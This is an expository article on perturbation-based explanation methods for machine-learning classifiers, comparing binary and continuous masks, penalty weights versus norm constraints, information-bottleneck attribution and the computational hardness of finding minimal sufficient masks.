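# Binary and continuous masks in perturbation-based explanations, and how norm constraints fix a mask's size

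## How a mask explains a model's output

A perturbation-based explanation shows which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depended on. To produce one, a researcher alters the input and measures how the output changes. Many of these methods search for a mask, a list with one number for each part of the input, where 1 keeps the part and 0 removes it. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the time steps of a recording or the channels inside a network. A binary mask contains only zeros and ones, while a continuous mask may contain any value from 0 to 1.

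Mask optimisation belongs to a wider field called attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts attribution methods into four families. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, divide the model's score among the parts of the input as a payoff is divided among players. Path methods add up gradients (rates of change of the score) along a route from a reference input to the real one. Gradient and backpropagation methods trace the score back through the network, usually in one pass. Perturbation methods run the model on altered inputs. They include mask optimisation, occlusion (sliding a patch across the picture), LIME (fitting a simple linear model to the scores of altered inputs) and RISE (averaging many random masks, weighted by score). Most of the methods in the survey aim for completeness, which means that the values add up to the difference between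 the score on the input and the score on the reference. Optimised masks lack this property, so a mask value of 0.7 on a pixel determines how much the pixel changes, not its share of the score.

### Changing the picture

This example uses a photograph of a robin, shrunk to a four-by-four grid of grey pixels, with numbers invented for illustration. Two pixels show the head, two show the breast and twelve show lawn. The picture is $x$, and $f(x)$ is the probability a classifier gives to "robin", here 0.90. The mask $m$ has sixteen entries, and $m(u)$ is the entry for pixel $u$.

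The classifier needs all sixteen pixel values to compute anything, so nobody can simply leave one out. Something must stand in for a removed pixel, and that substitute is the baseline. The rule that turns a picture and a mask into a changed picture is the perturbation operator, written $\Phi(x;m)$. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used three:

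- Constant: the new pixel is $m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu$, where $\mu$ is an average colour.
- Noise: the new pixel is $m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\eta(u)$, where $\eta(u)$ is a random Gaussian value drawn separately for each pixel.
- Blur: the new pixel is a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a Gaussian curve of standard deviation $\sigma_0(1-m(u))$, with $\sigma_0 = 10$ pixels.

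If a breast pixel has brightness 0.9 and the average colour is 0.5, the constant operator gives 0.9 where the mask is 1, 0.6 where it is 0.25, and 0.5 where it is 0. Full blur would turn the small picture almost uniformly grey because the blur is wider than the picture. The blur formula printed in 2017 has $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which would blur the pixels that the other two operators keep. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) have $1-m(u)$ in place of $m(u)$.

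Fong and Vedaldi wanted changes that resemble natural effects on a photograph, and treated the three operators as rough substitutes for a real model of how images form. They preferred blur, because constant colours and noise more easily create sharp artificial contrasts. But Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that blur fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains, and that the blurred picture still depends on the pixels it is meant to remove. A high score on a mostly blurred picture may therefore come partly from the blurred part.

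### The two games

With an operator in hand, Fong and Vedaldi pose two problems. The preservation game looks for a small part of the picture that, kept alone, keeps the score high:

$$\min_m\ \lambda\|m\|_1 - f(\Phi(x;m)).$$

The deletion game looks for a small part whose removal makes the score fall:

$$\min_m\ \lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f(\Phi(x;m)).$$

The L1 norm $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values. For a binary mask, it equals the number of pixels kept, and $\|1-m\|_1$ equals the number removed. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty per pixel. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) notes that a mask generator trained without such a penalty may produce a trivial mask that keeps or drops the entire image.

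The preservation and deletion games can give different masks for the same picture. Suppose the robin's head alone is enough for a score of 0.60, and so is the breast alone. In the preservation game, the mask can keep just the two head pixels or just the two breast pixels. In the deletion game, it has to remove all four, because either pair would still support the label. When a picture contains redundant evidence, a preservation mask may therefore leave out pixels that would have been enough on their own.

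Comparing formulas across papers also requires checking whether a mask marks what to keep or what to remove. Sarpong and Commey write the deletion problem with the penalty $\|z\|_1$ for a mask $z$, though elsewhere in their survey $z=1$ means "keep". If it meant "keep" here too, the all-zero mask would remove everything with no size penalty, so their formula works only if $z$ marks what to remove.

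A mask's usefulness is clearest when it contradicts expectation. On a photograph that the classifier labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask covered a spoon and largely left out the jar of sauce. When they perturbed each object by hand, perturbing the spoon lowered the score more than perturbing the jar. In some of the training images for that class, which they also checked, spoons appeared to outnumber jars.

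### From a search over subsets to gradient descent

With binary masks, both games require choosing a subset of the pixels. A picture with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ subsets. The robin has 65,536, few enough for a computer to try them all, but a mask of 28 by 28 cells, the size Fong and Vedaldi used, allows $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. Covert and colleagues note that finding an exact solution generally requires checking every subset. Fixing the number of kept pixels at $k$ reduces the robin's masks to 1,820 for $k=4$, but large pictures still have far too many to try.

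The usual solution is to relax the problem by letting each mask value lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A binary mask can change only in jumps, so the score has no slope with respect to the mask values. With a continuous mask, the software can use backpropagation, the same method used to train networks, to compute how a small change in each value would affect the objective. It then repeatedly shifts all the values a little in the direction that lowers the objective. The size term has to change too, because the L0 norm, which counts the non-zero entries, has no useful slope either. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the L1 penalty as a relaxation of an L0 problem that is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm for it is known. The two norms are equal on binary masks but can differ on continuous ones, and the relaxed problem does not require the final values to be 0 or 1.

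### The 2017 objective, term by term

Fong and Vedaldi found that the bare deletion game often produces adversarial masks, which lower the score by creating an unnatural pattern. Their full objective therefore has more in it:

$$\min_{m}\ \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f(\Phi(x_\tau;m))\big].$$

The last term is the score, which in their experiments is the probability that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gives to the target class. $x_\tau$ is the picture after a random shift of 0 to 3 pixels, called jitter, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over these shifts. A mask that works only when it lines up exactly with particular pixels loses its effect when the picture shifts, while a mask that covers the robin's head still covers most of it.

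The first term is the L1 penalty on the amount removed. The middle term is total variation, which measures how much the mask changes from each pixel to its neighbours, with each difference raised to the power $\beta$. In the robin picture, removing the central two-by-two block creates eight places where a removed pixel touches a kept one. Removing four non-adjacent pixels along the edges creates twelve. Both masks have the same L1 penalty, but the block has lower total variation.

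The exponent in the smoothness term matters when the mask is continuous. A drop from 1 to 0 between two neighbours adds a penalty of 1 at any exponent. Suppose the mask descends in ten steps of 0.1 instead. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) uses absolute differences, so the total penalty is still 1. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* uses squared differences, which reduce it to 0.1. Fong and Vedaldi set $\beta = 3$, which reduces it to 0.01. Their smoothness term therefore penalises this gradual edge a hundred times less than a sharp one, which works against a binary result.

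Fong and Vedaldi also take two measures that are not in the formula. They optimise the coarse 28-by-28 mask, which they enlarge eightfold and blur so that fine patterns cannot form. The starting mask is the smallest centred disc that achieves 99 per cent of the score reduction from fully blurring the image. They then run 300 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method, with $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$.

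### Three quantities without a common unit

Those two weights are a problem because nothing about the classifier determines them. If the penalties are sums over the 28-by-28 mask, as in the formula, removing all 784 cells adds a penalty of about 0.08, on a scale where the score runs from 0 to 1. One sharp edge between two neighbouring cells adds 0.01, as much as removing a hundred cells. A sharp-edged square of ten by ten cells would add 0.01 for its size and 0.40 for its outline. Fong and Vedaldi themselves raised $\lambda_1$ tenfold and lowered $\beta$ to 2 when they tested how well the masks locate objects.

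Fong and colleagues' main objection in 2019 was that the model's response, the mask's area and its regularity "are not commensurate", and that different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. The robin picture shows this effect even without the smoothness term. The table gives the best score for masks of several sizes and, for three values of the per-pixel penalty $\lambda$, the total $\lambda\|m\|_1 - f$ that the preservation game minimises.

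| Pixels kept | Score | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.58 | −0.50 | **−0.30** |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.76 | **−0.60** | −0.20 |
| 8 | 0.88 | **−0.80** | −0.48 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.90 | −0.74 | −0.10 | 1.50 |

The smallest $\lambda$ selects the bird and some lawn, the middle value selects the bird, and the largest selects only half of it. The three masks cannot be ranked by their best totals, because each total weights size differently against the score. A weight that suits one setting also does not carry over to the next. The same $\lambda$ is a far weaker penalty against a classifier's raw score, which may reach 10 or 20, than against the probability computed from it, which is at most 1. Doubling the picture's height and width quadruples the number of pixels in any region but only doubles the length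 of its outline, which shifts the balance between the size and smoothness terms.

Minimizing the weighted sum always gives the best mask of its size, because another mask of equal size with a higher preservation score would have a lower total. However, the user cannot choose the size directly, and some sizes may be impossible to obtain. Suppose the best three-pixel mask for the robin scores 0.65. Its total is $3\lambda - 0.65$, while the totals for the best two-pixel and four-pixel masks average $3\lambda - 0.70$. At least one of those two totals is therefore lower than the three-pixel total, so no value of $\lambda$ returns a three-pixel mask.

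Weighted sums are still used. In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) add up a score term, an area term and a shape term for a mask bounded by a smooth closed curve. They call the area weight, which sets how much the score term must improve to justify extra area, "a user preference", and adjust it automatically during the run. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes a variant of the 2017 method that drops the L1 term, the total-variation term and the jitter, and stops when the class probability has fallen to chance. This removes the weights, but the mask's size then depends on the path the descent takes.

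Two other responses limit the mask's size instead of penalising it. Fong and colleagues fix the area of a binary mask, the fraction of the picture it keeps, and maximise only the score among sufficiently smooth masks of that area. To compute the mask, they still let its values vary between 0 and 1, with a strong penalty that keeps them close to 0 or 1. Masks for 5, 10 and 20 per cent of a picture then show which part of each size gives the highest score, and these scores can be compared. Work on binary masks has since moved towards direct search. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the best set of exactly $k$ image regions by repeated sampling, without gradients. Search methods of this type now lead on insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove regions in order of importance and measure how the score changes.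 Gu and colleagues cite the 2017 and 2019 mask methods as earlier work with only moderate faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on.

The other approach keeps the mask continuous and constrains its norm. In *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) start from a weighted objective much like the one above, whose first term is the expected squared change in the score when random values replace the removed parts. They then drop the weight and require $\|m\|_1 \le k$ instead, with every value between 0 and 1. The user therefore doesn't have to tune $\lambda$ by hand, and they note that Fong and Vedaldi's problem could take the same form. *SSplain* (2025), which explains classifiers of an eye disease in premature infants, constrains sparsity but keeps a weighted penalty for smoothness, so one weight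 must still be chosen.

The L1 norm of a binary mask is the number of pixels it keeps, so a fixed area and an L1 budget can be set to the same number. However, the two constraints allow different masks. On the robin picture, an L1 budget of 4 allows either the four bird pixels at full strength or eight pixels at 0.5. Fong and colleagues design their area constraint to exclude the mask with eight half-strength pixels, while Macdonald and colleagues accept it as a solution.

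## What a mask value between 0 and 1 means

Whether a mask with eight pixels set to 0.5 explains anything depends on what 0.5 means. Researchers have interpreted such values as a weakened input, a degree of importance, the probability that a pixel is kept, or an amount of information. Each interpretation is a different claim and requires a different experiment on the model.

### One pixel, several experiments

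Take a breast pixel of the robin, with brightness 0.9 and a baseline of 0.5, and leave the rest of the picture alone. Suppose the classifier's score depends on the pixel's brightness $b$ in this way, with numbers again invented for illustration:

$$f(b) = 0.675 + 0.25\,b - 0.30\,h(b), \qquad h(b) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|b-0.7|}{0.1}\right).$$

A brighter breast makes "robin" more likely. The term $h$ is a detector that responds only to brightness between 0.6 and 0.8, perhaps because another bird in the training pictures has a breast of that shade. The score is 0.90 with the pixel kept and 0.80 when the baseline replaces it.

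Under the simplest reading, a mask value of 0.5 means a half-strength input. The constant operator fades the pixel to brightness 0.7, where the detector responds fully, and the score drops to 0.55. This is lower than the score with the pixel either fully present or fully removed.

If 0.5 is a probability, the pixel keeps its full brightness in half of the trials and takes the baseline value in the other half, so the average score is 0.85. The explainer PGExplainer also uses probabilities. It trains a predictor that gives the probability of selecting each connection in a graph (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*).

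In the information reading, a mask value between 0 and 1 mixes the pixel with random noise. If the pixel has brightness 0.9 and the noise has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, an equal mixture has an average brightness of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Treatment of the pixel | Brightness the classifier receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Replaced by the baseline | 0.50 | 0.80 |
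| Faded to half strength | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Kept with probability 0.5 | 0.90 or 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Mixed equally with noise | about 0.70, varying | 0.74 |

All three half-way treatments have the same average brightness, and without the detector all three would score 0.85. Their scores differ once the score no longer changes linearly with the input.

They also differ in what we can learn from them about the pixel's absence. Covert and colleagues count a part as removed only if the output does not depend on its original value. Suppose the original pixel changes from 0.9 to 0.1. With a mask value of 0 and a constant fill, the classifier receives 0.5 either way. When the pixel is faded to half strength, the classifier receives 0.7 in one case and 0.3 in the other, so fading does not remove the pixel, and we can't use the score of 0.55 to learn about the picture without it. Random keeping does remove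 the pixel in half of its trials, so anyone who knows the scores of 0.90 and 0.85 can work out the score without the pixel, 0.80. The noise mixture removes the pixel only when the mask value reaches 0.

The optimisation gives little support for reading mask values as degrees of importance, although people often read them that way. Fong and colleagues define only the two end points, where 1 means that a pixel strongly contributes to the output and 0 means that it doesn't. They allow values in between so that they can use gradients. Suppose a head pixel adds 0.40 to the score once it has at least a quarter of its strength, while a lawn pixel adds up to 0.10 in proportion to its strength. With a penalty of 0.05 per pixel, the best preservation mask gives the head pixel 0.25 and the lawn pixel 1, so the lawn pixel ranks higher by mask value even though the head pixel adds more to the score.

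Partial blur is hard to describe as a single fraction because the same mask value can remove most of the fine pattern on a feather but barely change a mountain. If the maximum blur is 10 pixels, a mask value of 0.5 means a blur of 5 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep about 29 per cent of their contrast under the 5-pixel blur and less than 1 per cent under the full blur. A pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 95 per cent under the 5-pixel blur and 82 per cent under the full blur.

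### The argument for binary masks

A user wants an explanation to show how the model treats ordinary inputs, so the test inputs should be ones the model can handle. Fong and Vedaldi argue for avoiding artifacts because the images that provoke nonsensical outputs almost never occur when a network operates normally.

A mask value between 0 and 1 blends the original image with a replacement. In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) warn that a classifier may put such a blend in a completely different class. They compare this with human vision. If someone blends a photograph of a person half-way into a photograph of a hallway, a viewer sees something more like a ghost than a person who is 50 per cent present.

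If both premises hold, the score on a blend can reflect the model's response to the blending itself rather than to the loss of the original content, and a search that relies on such scores can produce a distorted mask. For the breast pixel, with a penalty of 0.05 for removing it completely, the total in the deletion game is 0.90 if the pixel stays, 0.85 if it goes and 0.575 at half strength. A continuous search would settle at half strength and report the pixel as half removed, although the low score comes from a shade that was not in the original picture.

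The argument for binary masks also assumes that the model copes better with fully kept and fully replaced parts than with partly replaced ones, and this is its weakest step. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, argue that every way of removing evidence also introduces some. For example, a flat green fill may suggest grass and so raise the score of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. A binary mask doesn't prevent this, and its hard edges add contours that weren't in the photograph. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* likewise describes blurred, noisy and greyed-out pictures as often unrealistic, and uses a generative model to fill in the removed regions.

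The argument is much stronger when the fill is realistic. If a generative model replaces the robin with convincing lawn, a binary mask yields an ordinary photograph of a lawn, while a value of 0.5 yields a half-transparent robin. With a flat grey fill, both pictures look strange, and the argument doesn't show that the binary one is less strange.

Dabkowski and Gal show a mask whose changes to a photograph of a tabby cat are almost invisible, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat. Such a mask needs values only slightly below 1, which a binary mask can't have because it must replace each part completely or leave it alone. A binary mask can still form an unnatural pattern out of full replacements, so Dabkowski and Gal's precautions would remain useful. They penalise ragged masks and, each time they apply a mask, choose at random between a strong blur and a random colour with noise,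 so that no mask can rely on one particular fill.

### When partial values may be harmless

Some photographs are blurred by poor focus or movement, so a partly blurred robin may be a more familiar input than a partly transparent one. Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur for a related reason. Sagemüller and Verdier found some evidence against gradual blur, but their results were mixed. They compared it with a fade towards a blurred picture by checking whether the highest point of the resulting map fell on the labelled object. On 100 images from the COCO dataset, fading succeeded in 48.3 per cent of cases and gradual blur in 39.5 per cent. On the VOC dataset, gradual blur succeeded in 75.2 per cent and fading in 72.2 per cent. The two runs also used slightly different amounts of smoothing. Sagemüller and Verdier suspect that gradual blur is at a disadvantage because its starting picture has no fine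 detail, which may make the classifier behave quite differently.

To counter ghosts, they push each mask value slightly towards 0 or 1 between optimisation steps. At the strength they mostly used, 0.7 becomes about 0.73 and 0.5 stays the same. On the full sets, one variant of their method did better without this push, scoring 80.5 per cent rather than 76.4 on VOC and 46.2 rather than 40.6 on COCO, though it did worse on the difficult part of VOC. The test measures only where a map points, so the classifier could have misread many blends without affecting the scores. Still, there is no sign in these figures that partial values ruin a mask.

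A model's score may also change gradually with a feature whose strength varies in real inputs. For example, fog lowers a bird's contrast, and distance makes a sound quieter. If the score rises steadily with the strength of a part, a mask value of 0.5 shows how much of the effect remains at half strength, which no binary mask can show. A researcher can check whether the score rises steadily by running the model at several strengths. For the breast pixel, runs at mask values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would reveal the dip.

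A score outside the expected range may have a cause other than blending. In one of Fong and colleagues' examples, a mask that kept about 15 per cent of a porcupine photograph gave a higher score than the whole photograph, even though they had pushed the mask's values close to 0 or 1. The removed parts may have contained evidence against "porcupine", or the blur may have added evidence for it. We can't tell which from the score alone.

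### Half an edge in a graph

The complaint about partial values is stronger for graph networks. These models work on nodes joined by edges, and in each layer a node combines messages from its neighbours. A continuous edge mask multiplies each message by the edge's mask value, as in *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for networks that predict missing links in a knowledge graph. But a plain list of links, such as those between people in a social network, can't represent a partial link.

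Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem. They say any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the graph and so affect the explanation. By their assessment, GNNExplainer has the problem even though it includes a penalty that pushes values towards 0 or 1. PGExplainer and GraphMask largely reduce it by using a form of random sampling to produce nearly binary masks. ZORRO, which picks nodes and features one at a time, avoids it altogether.

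The term goes back at least to Dabkowski and Gal, who used it more broadly, to include evidence introduced by full removal. In that sense ZORRO also introduces evidence, because it replaces the features it doesn't select with random noise. Even deleting an edge can produce a value that no real graph would give. Suppose a node averages two messages, 1.0 and 0.2. Without the first edge, the average should be 0.2, but if the software multiplies the first message by 0 and still divides by two, the node receives 0.1. *RAW-Explainer* avoids this error by dividing by the effective number of neighbours. However, with a mask value of 0.5 on the first edge, the divisor is 1.5 and the node receives 0.47, which matches neither the graph with the edge nor the graph without it.

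One common response is to make the mask binary after the search. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a threshold between 0 and 1 can do this for any continuous mask, and *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) treats the step as necessary for extracting a subgraph. The final subgraph has no half-edges, but the explainer chose the mask values by scoring graphs that contained them. The subgraph therefore needs to be run through the model again after thresholding before anyone can rely on it.

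*RAW-Explainer* keeps the continuous values and proposes scoring them with a network other than the original. This may give more sensible scores for partially masked edges, but the scores no longer come from the network being explained. Fractional weights cause the least trouble where edges carry measured strengths, such as traffic on a road. A weight of 0.5 may be an ordinary input there, which makes the case for binary masks much weaker.

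### Measuring information in bits

The best case for continuous masks comes from a method that gives partial values a defined meaning. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, introduced information-bottleneck attribution, which adds noise inside a trained network and measures how much information still gets through. The mask applies to a layer's features, the numbers that the network has computed from the picture up to that point. If $R$ is a feature and $m$ its mask value, the next layer receives

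$$Z = mR + (1-m)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as that feature has across many pictures. At 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at 0 the next layer receives only noise.

The search minimises the classification error plus a weighted measure of the information that passes. For each feature, this measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of the mixture is from that of pure noise. If the feature lies $z$ standard deviations from its mean, it works out as

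$$D = -\ln(1-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-m)^2 + m^2 z^2\right] - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. At $m = 0.5$, a feature exactly at its mean passes 0.46 bits, and one that lies two standard deviations away passes 1.18 bits. The explanation shows these bits, not the mask values, so a value of 0.5 has a definite meaning only together with the feature it applies to. As $m$ approaches 1, $D$ grows without limit. A binary mask would give every feature either zero or infinitely many bits, so this method depends on partial values.

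To explain one picture, Schulz and colleagues start with nearly all the information passing ($m \approx 0.993$) and take ten optimisation steps, each with ten noise samples. They then add up the bits over the features at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the picture. Their measure never underestimates the amount of information, so if a region has zero bits, the network doesn't need that region's information for its prediction.

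Schulz and colleagues point out that, despite this guarantee, the network might still use information from a zero-bit region when no noise is added. As in the preservation game, the search may keep only the robin's head and give the breast zero bits. They also acknowledge that the method may discard some evidence when a picture contains several objects of the same class.

In experiments by Schulz and colleagues, the method did better than ten established alternatives in five of six settings. The most telling test measured the share of the highest-scored pixels that fell inside a box drawn around the object, using 11,849 pictures. This share was 0.620 for one network and 0.593 for another, compared with 0.468 and 0.441 for the best competitors. A second test, which removed image tiles in order of their scores, deserves less weight because Schulz and colleagues had used it to choose their settings.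 None of the ten alternatives optimises a mask on the input, so the results don't show whether information-based masks are better than binary ones.

The objection about unfamiliar inputs also partly applies to noise. Schulz and colleagues matched its mean and variance to the real features so that later layers would receive values in their usual range. But if $m$ is 0.5 for every picture, the mixture has half the variance of the original feature. The noise is also independent from one feature to the next, whereas neighbouring features in a real picture tend to vary together.

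### Later work on the bottleneck

Others first took up the problem of getting from features back to pixels. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) note that enlarging a feature map only approximates the information in the pixels, and makes sense only for networks that preserve the picture's layout. Moving the bottleneck closer to the input doesn't solve this, because it overestimates information more there. In their example, the broom the network had recognised disappears from the map as the bottleneck moves to earlier layers.

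One method first puts a bottleneck at a deep layer. It then trains a generative model to find input noise that has the same effect at that layer, and uses the result as a starting assumption for a mask on the pixels. The number of bits assigned to each pixel depends on this assumption. Where the assumption already lets a pixel through completely, the pixel gets zero bits whatever its mask value. The result measures information relative to the earlier stage, so it is harder to interpret than a plain count of bits.

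*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the method to text by adding up the information for each token, a word or piece of a word. For models that match pictures with captions, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, argue that random noise makes the method's explanations vary between runs, and that the choice of weight on the information term can change them completely. They add that the divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish evidence for a caption from evidence against it. In their example, the earlier method highlights a cat's face when the subject is a dog.

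Zhu and colleagues reduce the noise to zero, which leaves the feature multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. They report that their explanations for images are on average 9 per cent better than those of earlier methods. However, their upper bound on the information is proportional to $m^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, so without noise it becomes infinite for every mask value above 0. A larger value still lets more of the feature through, but it no longer corresponds to a finite number of bits, and a value of 0.5 again means that the feature is at half strength.

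Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, found that a bottleneck keeps whatever helps to predict the caption, even when the caption belongs to another picture, and so explains a match that doesn't exist. They add a small network that estimates how unreliable each image-caption pair is and increases the noise accordingly. On completely mismatched pairs, their maps largely fade out. As a result, mask values are no longer comparable between pairs. At a mask value of 0.5, the noise may be as strong as the signal for one pair and four times as strong for another.

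Other researchers build the bottleneck into the network during training. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this for vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches, by limiting the information that passes between patches. A network trained this way has learned to work with noisy signals, so partial values no longer give it signals unlike those in training. This answers the main argument for binary masks, but only for networks trained with the bottleneck.

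## What each norm measures, and what kind of mask it favours

Most methods measure a mask's size by taking a norm of its values, though some count the bits of information that get through it. For binary masks, the common norms all amount to counting the parts kept. When a mask contains partial values, the norms measure its size differently, and the choice of norm affects whether the best mask keeps a few parts in full or many parts weakly.

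### Three measures of size

For a mask $m$ with values $m_1,\dots,m_n$ between 0 and 1, the L0, L1 and L2 norms are

$$\|m\|_0 = \#\{i : m_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|m\|_1 = \sum_i m_i, \qquad \|m\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}.$$

The L0 norm counts the parts that the mask keeps at any strength, and the L1 norm adds up the strengths. The L2 norm is the ordinary distance from the all-zero mask. (Strictly speaking, L0 isn't a norm. Doubling every value should double a norm, but it leaves the count unchanged.)

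Squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, so a binary mask that keeps $k$ parts has an L0 norm, an L1 norm and a squared L2 norm of $k$. The L2 norm itself is $\sqrt{k}$, which means that an L2 budget equivalent to four pixels is 2. On the sixteen-pixel robin, partial values pull the measures apart:

| Mask | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels at 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 pixels at 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
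| 16 pixels at 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 pixels at 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Halving a mask value halves its contribution to the L1 norm but quarters its contribution to the squared L2 norm. So a mask with $k$ parts at full strength has the same squared L2 norm as one with $4k$ parts at half strength.

Under an L0 limit, a mask value of 0.01 counts as much as a value of 1. *SSplain* allows either an L0 or an L1 limit. If the score rises with every mask value, partial values have no advantage under the L0 limit, but they are still allowed. With the brightness detector, the breast pixel lowers the score most at half strength, so a deletion game that limits only the number of altered pixels would still return 0.5 for it.

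The L1 and L2 norms also differ in how much they grow when a mask value increases slightly. Raising a value from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the L1 norm but only 0.01 to the squared L2 norm. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.1 to the L1 norm and 0.19 to the squared L2 norm. A squared L2 penalty therefore favours keeping many parts weakly over bringing any of them to full strength. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) describes the same contrast for activations, the numbers inside a network, in vision transformers trained with either penalty. Both penalties reduced the share of non-zero activations. At similar sparsity, the network trained with the L1 penalty was notably more accurate on altered inputs, which suggests that suppressing small activations matters more in that setting than shrinking large ones. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for explanation masks.

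In the deletion game, weak changes that add little to the norm are a danger. Suppose a mask removes 5 per cent of the strength of every pixel in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The amount removed has an L1 norm of about 2,509, the same as fully removing 2,509 pixels. Its squared L2 norm is only about 125, so under an L2 limit this faint change to the whole picture counts the same as fully removing 125 pixels. Dabkowski and Gal's nearly invisible change to the tabby cat was of this general kind, and an L2 limit on the amount removed is the weakest of the three protections against such changes.

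### How hard it is to find the smallest binary mask

Many users want a short list of parts that is enough for the model's decision. Finding the shortest such list is extremely hard in general, even approximately. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves this for Boolean functions, which take $d$ inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. A set of inputs is "$\delta$-relevant" if the output stays the same with probability at least $\delta$ when those inputs are held fixed and all the others are replaced with fair coin flips. The problem is to decide whether a $\delta$-relevant set of at most $k$ inputs exists.

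For $\delta$ from one half up to but not including 1, this problem is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. It requires a search over subsets, and even checking a single subset exactly is hard, because it means counting how many of the possible coin flips preserve the output. Sampling makes the check much easier if it only has to distinguish sets that reach $\delta$ from sets that fall below $\delta-\gamma$. In that case, $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ random trials give the right answer with probability at least two thirds. For $\gamma = 0.1$ that is 220 trials, however many inputs the function has.

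The search is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Keeping all $d$ inputs is already within a factor of $d$, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result than that. Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute, but efficient approximations exist for some cases.

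The proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true. Wäldchen and colleagues build a larger function that returns 1 if the formula is true or if every input in a long extra block is 1. The input to be explained is all ones. They also replace each variable in the formula with several copies, and count the variable as 1 only if all its copies are 1. Fixing a variable's copies at their input values therefore sets it to 1, while leaving them random almost certainly sets it to 0.

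If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, the copies of the variables that are 1 in that setting form a small relevant set. If no setting does, only the long block can keep the output at 1, so a relevant set must contain nearly all of the block, which can be much longer than the small set. An algorithm that approximated the smallest size well could therefore be used to decide whether the formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem.

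*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) extends this result to neural networks. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, can represent the functions in the proof with a constant number of layers and a moderate number of units. *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) concludes that no algorithm will provably find small relevant sets even where they exist. This must mean no efficient algorithm, since trying every subset would eventually find them.

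Image masks often use a fixed fill instead of random values, so one run of the network is enough to check a mask, but finding a small sufficient set is still hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for ReLU networks with $n$ inputs and a fixed baseline, it is NP-hard to approximate the smallest sufficient set within a factor of $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) finds the same kind of hardness even for decision trees, which people often choose because they are easy to read.

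Fixing the area in advance doesn't avoid the problem, because a method that always found the best mask of a given size could also find the smallest sufficient mask, by trying sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on until the score was high enough. But these results all concern the worst case. Their proofs use functions built to encode logic puzzles, and a classifier trained on photographs may be far easier to explain. The results rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to work for every network, but they don't rule out finding good masks for the networks people use.

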